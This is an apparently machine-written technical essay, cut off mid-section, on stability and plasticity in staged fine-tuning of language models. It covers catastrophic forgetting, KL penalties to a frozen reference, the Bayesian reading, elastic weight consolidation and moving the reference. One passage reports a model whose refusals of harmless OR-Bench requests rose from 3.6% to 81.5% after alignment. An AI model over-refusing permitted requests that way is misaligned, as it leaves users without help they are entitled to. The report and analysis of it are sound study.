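# Stability and plasticity in language models fine-tuned in stages: what it costs to stay close to a fixed reference model

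## Training a language model in stages: what is kept and what is learned

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers turn the model into a chat assistant by training it in several rounds. The first round uses trillions of tokens of general text. Each later round, called a stage, starts from the weights that the previous round produced and uses a much smaller dataset with its own objective.

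Each training stage updates the same weights, so a stage that improves a model's coding may also make it worse at Italian or more likely to help with a burglary. Stability is how much of its earlier behaviour and ability a model keeps after a new stage. Plasticity is how well it learns what the new stage should teach. To protect stability, developers commonly penalize the model's distance from a frozen copy of itself, but this penalty grows with any change, including the changes they want.

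### From raw text to a chat model

Pretraining comes before everything else. The network sees a text of T tokens and training lowers its average surprise at each one, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, write as

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t).

The result is a base model, which has learned grammar and a great many facts but only continues text. It may well follow a question with another question.

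Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses nearly the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. In preference training, the next stage, people or a judging model mark which of two responses is better. In the older method, developers fit a separate reward model to these judgements and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

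In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a reward model or a program that checks a sum or runs code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, points out that RL can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, so it depends heavily on the training that came before. In one of the book's examples, a short SFT pass over a few hundred well-formed solutions was enough to make some attempts pass and others fail, which gave RL differences in score to learn from.

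Release doesn't end the sequence. A customer may fine-tune the model on company documents, or somebody may patch its safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, took VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from another developer, and retrained it to refuse harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses on 200 test prompts fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. (The judge model that scored the test had also supplied the training reward, so the gain may look better than it is.)

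Many fine-tuning updates use LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 in total.

### One model, stage by stage

Apertus 1.5 is an open model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Its developers published scores and checkpoints along the way, so the version with 8 billion parameters is easy to follow. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that it started from an older Apertus model and was pretrained on about 4 trillion more tokens, which added images and audio and extended the longest input to 262,144 tokens. The base model scored 54.8% at that length on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs.

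The team then ran SFT on a mixture that included 3.7 million text conversations, with training sequences of at most 16,384 tokens. Afterwards, the model's RULER score at full length was 8.3%. Its score at 8,000 tokens had fallen by less than three points, so anyone testing the chat model on ordinary prompts would have noticed little wrong. A second SFT stage at full length, on about 35 billion tokens, brought the full-length score back up to 44.9%.

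The RL stage that followed rewarded checkable answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, over roughly a million sampled responses. The model then wrote 12 responses to each prompt for DPO, and a judge model picked the best and the worst as a pair. The last stage was deliberately small, using 8,354 prompts to bring the model closer to the Apertus charter, a published statement of how the models should behave. A judge given the charter wrote feedback on each response, and the model was trained towards the probabilities it produced when that feedback was in its input.

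| Score, in % | After both SFT stages | After RL | After DPO | After charter stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| Function calling (BFCL v3) | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| Agreement with the charter | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Inputs of 256k tokens (RULER) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 50.5 |

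Most of these results are good. RL and DPO even improved the model's handling of long inputs, though neither stage included any in its training data. The charter stage had its intended effect but lowered the mathematics score by 3.2 points and the function-calling score by 4.7, a modest amount of forgetting.

A score can also fall because of a mismatch in training settings, rather than because new learning displaced old. On the larger, 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, the charter stage hurt mathematics so badly that the team left that stage out of the release. They later traced the drop to a tokenizer setting that differed between two training runs. After they fixed the setting, training was stable and most abilities stayed at the same level.

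Safety also changes between stages. Latif and colleagues tested checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model trained with SFT, preference tuning and RL in the same order (*Olmo 3*, 2025). On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0%. The chat version's rate was 3.0% after SFT, 5.3% after DPO and 3.9% after RL. With 436 prompts, the gap between 3.0% and 3.9% is about four answers and could easily be noise. On AILuminate, a larger set of 1,200 prompts, the rate rose from 4.8% after SFT to 8.9% after DPO and 9.8% after RL, which is about sixty more unsafe answers after RL than after SFT. The later stages therefore seem to have undone a little of what the model learned in SFT, while leaving it far safer than the base model.

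### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on 17 facts involving two. After a single pass through the new facts, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly. Adding units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections did not prevent the loss. The loss also depended on training in sequence. In a companion experiment, a network trained on two lists of word pairs together learned both without difficulty. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in models of recognition memory the following year. This abrupt loss became known as catastrophic forgetting, and the wider difficulty of building a network that takes in new information without losing old information is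 called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

These networks forget because each fact is spread over many weights and each weight serves many facts, so training only on new facts shifts weights that the old ones depend on. The kinds of remedy haven't changed very much. Chen and colleagues sort them into rehearsal (keep showing the network old examples), regularisation (penalise changes that would hurt old tasks) and architecture (give new tasks their own weights). Anthony Robins was already proposing rehearsal in 1995.

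### Measuring what a model keeps and gains

Suppose a model goes through T tasks in order, and write a(t, i) for its score on task i after training on task t. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, use two averages over such scores. Backward transfer compares each old task at the end of the sequence with the same task just after the model learned it:

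BWT = average over i = 1, …, T−1 of [ a(T, i) − a(i, i) ].

A negative value is forgetting. New-task gain, which they call operational forward transfer, compares each task just after its own training with the same task just before:

gain = average over i = 2, …, T of [ a(i, i) − a(i−1, i) ].

Both formulas contain a(i, i), the score straight after learning, but a higher a(i, i) raises one result and lowers the other. The table has invented numbers for one task in the middle of a sequence.

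| Method | Before its stage | Just after | End of sequence | Gain | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 | 80 | 50 | +60 | −30 |
| Very strong penalty | 20 | 24 | 24 | +4 | 0 |
| Moderate penalty | 20 | 74 | 68 | +54 | −6 |

The model trained with the very strong penalty is the worst in the table, even though its forgetting is exactly zero. It learned almost nothing, so it had almost nothing to forget, and its final score is still lower than that of the model that forgot thirty points. It would rank best of the three on backward transfer alone, so claims about stability mean little unless the gain from training is reported with them.

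Researchers working on chat models often use looser versions of the same idea. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measures stability as the change in average accuracy on five general benchmarks between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and plasticity as average accuracy on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. ("Loss of plasticity" also has a narrower sense, a network's declining ability to learn anything new after very long training.)

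Measured forgetting also depends on whether one tests a model's outputs or what its inner layers retain. Kim and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of classification tasks, and plain fine-tuning left an average accuracy of 11% at the end. They then froze the inner layers and retrained only the last one, which turns the network's internal state into words. Accuracy rose to 75%, against 96% for a model trained on all the tasks together, so the inner layers had kept much of what looked lost. Because the retraining used data from each task just before the test on it, the result is evidence of how much can be recovered rather than a fix for forgetting. Users see only the outputs, which are still 11% accurate without this retraining.

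Their measurements also suggest that LoRA preserves more of what a model has already learned than full fine-tuning does, but learns less from new tasks. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' queries, they scored how cleanly the inner layers of a one-billion-parameter model separated the classes. On old tasks, that separation fell by 1.9 points with LoRA and 3.7 with full fine-tuning. On new tasks, it rose by 2.7 points with LoRA and 6.1 with full fine-tuning.

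### KL divergence

Testing every old ability during training would be slow, and developers can't list them all anyway. A cheaper quantity is how far the model's distribution over responses has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, with π for the model in training and π_ref for the model one compares it with,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

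where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The old model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After some training, the new model gives each half the time. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats. With the two models swapped, it is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, and the choice of direction matters.

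Suppose the old model gave responses A and B equally often and the new one gives only A. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. If instead the old model gave only A and the new one gives A and B equally often, the two values swap. Reverse KL, which puts the new model first, therefore penalizes dropping old responses lightly and adding new ones heavily. Forward KL, which puts the old model first, does the opposite.

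RL normally uses reverse KL because a trainer can estimate it by sampling responses from the current model and averaging the log-ratio over them, without summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible. SFT amounts to lowering the forward KL from the example data to the model.

A new model can lose a useful response even when its reverse KL from the old model is small. If the old model gave that response 1% of the time, the new one never does, and nothing else changes, the reverse KL is about 0.01 nats. The KL is also averaged only over prompts in the training set, so the new model can stay close to the old one on those and drift far from it on others.

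### Charging for distance from a reference

The copy from which training measures distance is the reference model. In RL it's usually the model as it stood when the stage began, frozen, and the training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference model. In supervised training, the same kind of penalty is added to the loss, usually with coefficient λ. The reward-based objective can be read as Bayesian updating, because its optimum reweights the reference model's responses by their reward. A reference that stays frozen throughout training is then a fixed prior.

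In the earlier example, suppose B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0. Raising the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.5 then increases the average reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.05, well below the gain. At β = 1, the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain, so training will produce a smaller change. The calculation is the same whether B is the correct answer to a question the old model usually got wrong or a recipe for a nerve agent that a faulty reward happened to favour.

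Running the reference model takes memory and time. In one comparison run, Latif and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Their reference was a frozen copy of the released model, with β = 0.04. By their accounting, running this copy took a fifth of all the computation.

DPO has a reference too, though it's less visible. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that the method comes from the same KL-regularised objective. For a prompt x with a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

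−log σ( β·log[ π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β·log[ π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the better response relative to the worse, and counts both from where the reference had them.

The strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model varies a good deal. The Apertus team set β = 0.1 for the DPO stage in the table above and β = 25 for a length-normalised variant on their larger model, so β alone is of little use for comparing methods. Olmo 3's RL stage has no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

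One can also measure distance in the weights and pull them back towards their starting values at every step. The strength of this pull can be hard to tune. *PLATE* (2026) used it while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Middle English. At every strength tested, training diverged, swinging between catastrophic forgetting and failure to learn. The stability-plasticity dilemma predicts both failures, but the method was a baseline in a paper promoting another one, and baselines are not always tuned carefully.

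### Two meanings of "over-conservative"

Critics who call a KL penalty over-conservative mean that it blocks learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested a KL penalty on OpSwap, an arithmetic dataset with four tiers. On the lowest tier, which keeps the standard meaning of the operators, the model trained with the penalty scored 48.2, similar to ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three tiers, the training data contradicted the reference model's answers, and the model stayed close to the reference, scoring 0, 1 and 0. The same paper found only a modest loss from a KL penalty in a small RL experiment, so the penalty does not always block learning.

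People also use "conservative" for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests that look harmful, but this is a different fault from learning too little. Xu and colleagues measured over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of such requests. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them after SFT and 81.5% after the alignment stages, with most of the rise at DPO. Some of those prompts do deserve a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the final figure. The model became too cautious by changing a great deal, in a stage with a KL coefficient of 0.1. A model can have either fault without the other, and there is little reason to expect a weaker penalty to reduce over-refusal.

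### Four views of what to do

Some researchers would keep the fixed reference model because they think that rewards and datasets are unreliable and that a known starting point is the best protection against them.

Others would periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, or weaken the penalty where it does more harm than good.

A third group of researchers argues that a model trained on its own responses will stay near its old behaviour with little or no penalty.

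The remaining view is that developers should decide which behaviours matter and protect those directly, by using separate weights or by mixing old examples into the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found, mostly in very small models, that a model can generate such examples itself.

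## The case for penalising distance from a fixed reference model

People who keep a frozen reference model think that developers know the old model fairly well but know much less about what a new reward or dataset will do to it. Few of them think every change is bad. A short derivation shows the exact conditions under which a KL penalty lets the new model depart from the old one.

### What the penalised objective aims for

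For a single prompt, with r(y) for the reward of response y, the penalised objective is

J = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, finds the best π by turning the whole expression into one KL divergence. Dividing by −β and merging the two sums gives

−J/β = Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The quantities π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

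π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π\* back into the objective leaves

J = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. We get π\* by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the results sum to one.

At the optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, and a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimum, and doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β.

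### A response with one chance in a thousand

Suppose the reference model gives the wanted response with probability 0.001, and that response has a reward of 1 while every other response has a reward of 0. The odds on the wanted response start at 1 to 999, and the optimal policy multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,026, so the new odds are about 22 to 1.

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Probability at the optimum | KL from the reference, in nats |
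|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.96 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The probability of the wanted response changes abruptly with β, and exceeds one half only when β is below 1/ln(999), or about 0.145. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2, which a developer might consider a mild adjustment, turns a near-certain response into one that the model gives about one time in eight.

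The threshold changes slowly with the starting probability. A response that begins at 0.1 passes one half at β = 0.455, and one that begins at one in a million passes it at β = 0.072. The second response is a thousand times rarer than the one in the table, but it needs a β only about half as large. Defenders of the penalty can fairly say that it doesn't rule out rare responses, because the penalty for making a response likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

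If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same formula also limits the growth in probability of any response, or group of responses, to a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, a response that the reference gives one time in a billion can reach at most about 0.002%, even if a faulty reward gives it the maximum score. A single setting can therefore let a useful response go from one in a thousand to near certainty while keeping an extremely rare disastrous one very unlikely. But this protection depends on the disastrous response being rare under the reference, so one that began at one in a thousand would also rise to 0.96.

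Penalising distance from a fixed reference also limits total drift, which is probably the best argument for keeping the reference frozen. If a model scores at least as well on J as the reference, its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is at most 10 nats, however long training goes on and however wrong the reward is. Replacing the reference partway through resets the limit, because drift is then measured from the new reference. The guarantee also requires bounded rewards, and the scores of many reward models have no upper limit.

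This analysis describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. With 12 sampled responses per prompt, a response with probability 0.001 appears for about one prompt in 80, and RL has no sample of it to reinforce on the others. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them.

### The reference as a prior

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). The optimum, π\*, has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior.

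The derivation is easiest to follow with β = 1 and rewards that are never positive. Let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that response y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π\* is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive. We could sample from π\* without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding each with the probability that it is offensive. Fine-tuning aims to make the model produce this distribution directly. A smaller β gives the reward more weight. At β = 0.1, the reward has the same effect as conditioning on ten independent judgements that the response is inoffensive.

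In these terms, the prior odds against the response in the table were 999 to 1, so it needed a likelihood ratio above 999 to become more likely than not.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain what goes wrong without the penalty. A policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it arbitrarily over responses that tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were exhaustive, the best policy would answer every request for a poem with the same poem. In their view RL is the wrong frame for fine-tuning, because it looks for a best action and a language model should give a range of outputs. They also cite methods that minimise a different divergence without RL and still work well, and conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it keeps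 the model close to a target distribution.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The collapse occurs at the optimum, and a training run that stops early may end far from it. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, trained without a KL penalty and released the resulting model.

Under the Bayesian interpretation, the penalised objective is coherent if the reference model is a trustworthy prior. The interpretation can't show that a particular reference model is trustworthy, and exp(r/β) is a likelihood only because someone chose to treat it as one. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view is of little help in choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why average reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

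The Bayesian view gives one practical rule, which is to count each piece of evidence once. Someone who updates on a reward, makes the result the new prior and then updates on the same reward again has used the evidence twice. The result can, however, serve as the prior for new evidence. Adel's (2025) survey, *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, describes the standard scheme, in which the posterior after one task becomes the prior for the next. Applied to training in stages, this scheme supports keeping the reference fixed within a stage and replacing it with the newest model when the next stage begins.

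### Penalties on the weights

Adel's survey concerns probability distributions over weights, where the same logic leads to a different kind of penalty. The simplest version adds the squared distance from the old weights to the new task's loss:

loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) · Σ (θ_i − θ_old,i)².

Here θ_i is the i-th weight. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the old weights, with the same width in every direction. Moving a weight 0.01 from its old value adds the same penalty whether nothing depends on that weight or half the model's abilities do.

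Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested this penalty on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, with the image pixels shuffled differently for each task. The network forgot the first task much less than it did under ordinary training, but it couldn't learn the second properly. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), sets the strength of the penalty separately for each weight.

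The derivation begins with Bayes' rule for two tasks, A and B, whose data are independent given the weights:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B. Everything the network learned from task A is in the second term, which is too complicated to compute for a large network. EWC approximates it in four steps, which *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) sets out in full.

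1. Assume that training on A ended at a minimum, θ_A. The slope of −log p(θ | A) is zero there, so near θ_A the function looks like a bowl, ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This is the Laplace approximation, and it amounts to treating the posterior as a Gaussian.
2. Replace H with the number of training examples times the Fisher information matrix F, which needs only first derivatives. Huszár justifies this by assuming that the network predicts task A almost perfectly.
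3. Keep only the diagonal of F, which has one number per weight. The full matrix for a billion weights would have a billion billion entries.
4. Replace the number of examples with an adjustable strength, λ.

The result is

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_A,i)².

The Fisher information of a weight is the average of [∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ_i]² over inputs x from the old task and outputs y drawn from the old model. It is large when a small change in the weight noticeably changes the model's outputs. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between old and new outputs is approximately ½·δᵀFδ in either direction, where F is the Fisher information matrix. EWC therefore roughly approximates a KL penalty on the old task's inputs, whereas RL normally measures the KL divergence on the new task's prompts.

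A hypothetical example with two weights shows the benefit of scaling the penalty by each weight's importance. Both weights start at 0, and the new task's loss, ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², is lowest when both are 1. Their importances to the old task are 9 and 0.1. With λ = 1, EWC moves the first weight to 0.10 and the second to 0.91. The new task's loss falls from 1 to 0.41, and the estimated damage to the old task is 0.086. An unweighted squared penalty tuned to the same estimated damage moves both weights to 0.14, and the new task's loss falls only to 0.74.

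The weighting helps in experiments. On the shuffled digits, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network learned the new tasks well and kept the old ones. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scored so that human-level play on all ten would total 10. Ordinary training never got the total above 1. With EWC the agents learned several games, though they fell short of ten separately trained networks. They were also helped by a short-term store of experience for each game and a few game-specific weights. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compared Fisher weighting with equal weighting inside the same penalty, and Fisher weighting was significantly better.

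The gain looks smaller on a language model. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on a sequence of tasks from the TRACE benchmark. Without a penalty, the model's final score was 57.6% and it lost 11.4 points to forgetting. With EWC, it scored 59.7% and lost 7.6 points. These results come from the best settings found, so they may somewhat overstate EWC's benefit.

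### Where the approximation breaks

The quadratic approximation to task A's loss in step 1 is accurate only near θ_A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a good solution for task B to lie nearby, because a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well. If the solution is farther away, the penalty is a poor estimate of the harm to task A. Wiest notes that EWC computes each weight's importance at the end of the old task and never updates it, although the true sensitivities change as the weights move. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) addresses this by keeping a running average of squared gradients during fine-tuning, so that the set of protected weights can change.

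Ignoring the off-diagonal terms causes a different error. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but EWC penalises both changes. Raising both by 1 does twice the damage that EWC estimates. EWC therefore penalises some harmless changes and penalises some harmful ones too little, and no choice of λ corrects both errors.

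Kirkpatrick and colleagues found direct evidence that the Fisher information gives overconfident estimates of which weight changes are harmless. They trained an agent on one Atari game and added random noise to its weights. The agent coped better with noise that spared the important weights than with noise spread evenly, as it should if the Fisher information is a fair guide. But noise confined to directions that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher information, which should have done no harm, hurt performance as much as the noise that spared the important weights.

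The most awkward problem is in step 2. The derivation assumes a network that predicts the old task almost perfectly, and many implementations compute importance from the correct labels alone. Liu and Chang (2026) show in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that this makes the estimate nearly zero. Each example contributes in proportion to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so EWC gives less protection to the weights behind examples the network has learned better. The factor is 0.01 at p = 0.9 and 0.000001 at p = 0.999.

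Wiest found the opposite problem in a small network trained with 5% of its examples deliberately mislabelled. The network fitted these examples badly, and they supplied 78% of the total importance. Wiest's correction, which divides out the size of each example's error, reduced their share to 5%. In a held-out test on an image benchmark, the correction raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC, but on TRACE it did about as well as EWC. A bad estimate of importance may matter less for language models than these failures suggest, or the TRACE test may have been too small to show the difference.

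Part of the trouble comes from computing the Fisher information with only the correct label, when the proper definition averages over labels drawn from the model. With two classes, the proper factor is p(1 − p), which at p = 0.999 is about a thousand times larger than the shortcut's (1 − p)². In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared five versions found in published code, using ten classes of small images split into five tasks. Exact computation gave 84.9% accuracy and the correct-label shortcut 83.3%, against 69.5% with no penalty. The choice of version therefore affected accuracy much less than using EWC at all. However, the best λ differed between versions by orders of magnitude, so copying λ from a paper that used different code may give a penalty too weak to have any effect or so strong that it stops learning.

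Huszár found a further problem that appears at the third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights the network had after that task. But the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for A, so a second penalty centred on θ_A counts A's data twice and favours whatever the network learned first. The consistent version uses one penalty, centred on the latest weights, and adds together the importances from all earlier tasks. It also needs no more storage as tasks accumulate.

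### From melodies to chat models

The KL penalty came to language models from KL control, a branch of control theory that studies agents which maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to music. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody and froze a copy. They then used RL to teach a second network some rules of music theory, with a penalty for KL divergence from the copy. Listeners rated the second network's melodies more pleasing than the original network's. The method also improved a generator of drug-like molecules.

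Their reasons still largely apply. Nobody can write down a complete reward for a good tune, so they wanted to use rules to correct certain faults and have the model learn the rest from data. They also wanted varied melodies, and pointed out that earlier work used pretraining only as a starting point for RL, which could then overwrite what the model had learned.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to dialogue agents. Their rewards came from signs that a human partner was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and longer exchanges. The agents couldn't try out responses during training, so they learned from a fixed collection of conversations with more than 40 earlier models.

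In this setting, the agent estimates the future reward of each of 20,000 possible next words, and its estimates are noisy for words that seldom appear in the data. When it picks the word with the highest estimate, it tends to pick a word whose reward it has greatly overestimated. In ordinary RL, the agent would try the word and observe the reward. Here it can't, so it comes to favour the responses that the data covers least. A penalty for diverging from the pretrained model steers it back to realistic language, where there is enough data to estimate the reward.

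In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune pretrained language models with a reward model built from human judgements, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their reference was fixed but β was not. Lambert gives the rule, which compares the measured KL with a target:

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

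If the model drifts beyond the target distance from the reference, the penalty coefficient β grows by up to 2% per update, and if the model stays too close, β shrinks. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same distance from the reference, which makes them easier to compare. Later projects mostly went back to a small constant β.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions, with both a KL penalty and a term that continued training on pretraining text. It added the second term to reverse a drop in scores on public language benchmarks, which suggests that the KL penalty alone hadn't protected those abilities well enough.

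Some recent recipes omit the penalty. Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples and links the change to rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. If that is right, the case for a fixed reference is strongest when the reward comes from a learned model.

### What its defenders want to keep

A reward for cheerfulness contains no term for grammar. But the reference model gives garbled sentences very low probability, so the penalty increases if the fine-tuned model starts producing them. The least controversial reason for the penalty may be that the reference stands in for the many requirements that the reward's designers forgot or couldn't express.

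The argument that the penalty preserves diversity is good but conditional. At the optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, but reward models rarely score responses equally. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 changes them by a factor of 148. The model will lose variety even if the gap reflects only a judge's preference for bullet points.

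There is evidence that distance from the old model is an easily measured warning sign of lost general ability. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task's data, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. This doesn't prove that penalising KL prevents forgetting without impairing learning. The measurement also used forward KL, while the usual penalty uses reverse KL.

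The strongest reason for the penalty may be that it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was trained. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses sampled from the reference. A response that the reference gives one time in a billion will almost certainly not be among them, so any score for it is an extrapolation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) expresses this in terms of coverage, the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) that a policy reaches on any response. Guarantees for RLHF need a limit on this ratio. The penalty makes this requirement much weaker, because the limit then has to hold only for policies within some KL distance of the reference, rather than for every possible policy.

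A small KL divergence from the reference model doesn't ensure that each response's probability stays close to its reference value, so this is still an assumption. A model that raises a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, even though that probability has grown by a factor of ten million. The optimum π\* can't do this at a sensible β, because there is a ceiling on how far any response's probability can rise. A model could do it partway through training, or if the reward for that response were very large.

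The same paper also criticises reliance on one reference, because the new model will inherit that reference's quirks and gaps. It derives the exact optimum for a penalty spread over several references, which has the same form as before but replaces the single reference with a weighted geometric mean of them all. If one reference gives a response probability 0.001 and another gives it 0.1, equal weights make the combined prior 0.01 before rescaling. This helps when one reference undervalues a response, but a response that any reference gives zero probability still has zero probability in the combined prior.

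The last reason is that these penalties don't require keeping the earlier training data, which may be private, too large to store, or never available to the people doing the next stage. A KL penalty needs only the old model and the new prompts, and plain squared distance needs only the old weights. EWC needs old data once, to compute the importances, and then its users can delete the data and keep two extra numbers per weight. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model usually has the weights but not the training data. It can still use the KL or plain squared penalty, but for EWC it would have to estimate the importances from substitute text, which may not exercise the abilities it wants to keep.

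## The case for moving or loosening the reference

A reference model that stays frozen through several stages breaks the Bayesian rule that each posterior becomes the next prior. Each new stage uses the original prior again, so the penalty applies to any departure from it, including what the model learned in earlier stages. Researchers who move the reference during training mostly do so because long runs otherwise stall or deteriorate, but the Bayesian argument is easier to check.

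### How a later stage can undo a refusal

Suppose a base model refuses a certain harmful prompt with probability 0.10. A safety stage gives refusals a reward of 1 and other responses 0, with β = 0.2 and the base model as reference. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. This raises the odds of refusal by a factor of 148, from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, and the probability of refusal to 0.94.

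The developers then run a second stage at the same β that rewards only a friendly tone. If refusals and compliant answers are equally likely to be friendly, the new reward favours neither. In that case, the optimal model refuses with probability 0.10 again if the reference is still the base model, but the probability stays at 0.94 if the reference is the safety-trained model.

The lost refusals come from the penalty itself. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that an RL update with a KL penalty weights each sampled response by

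reward − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

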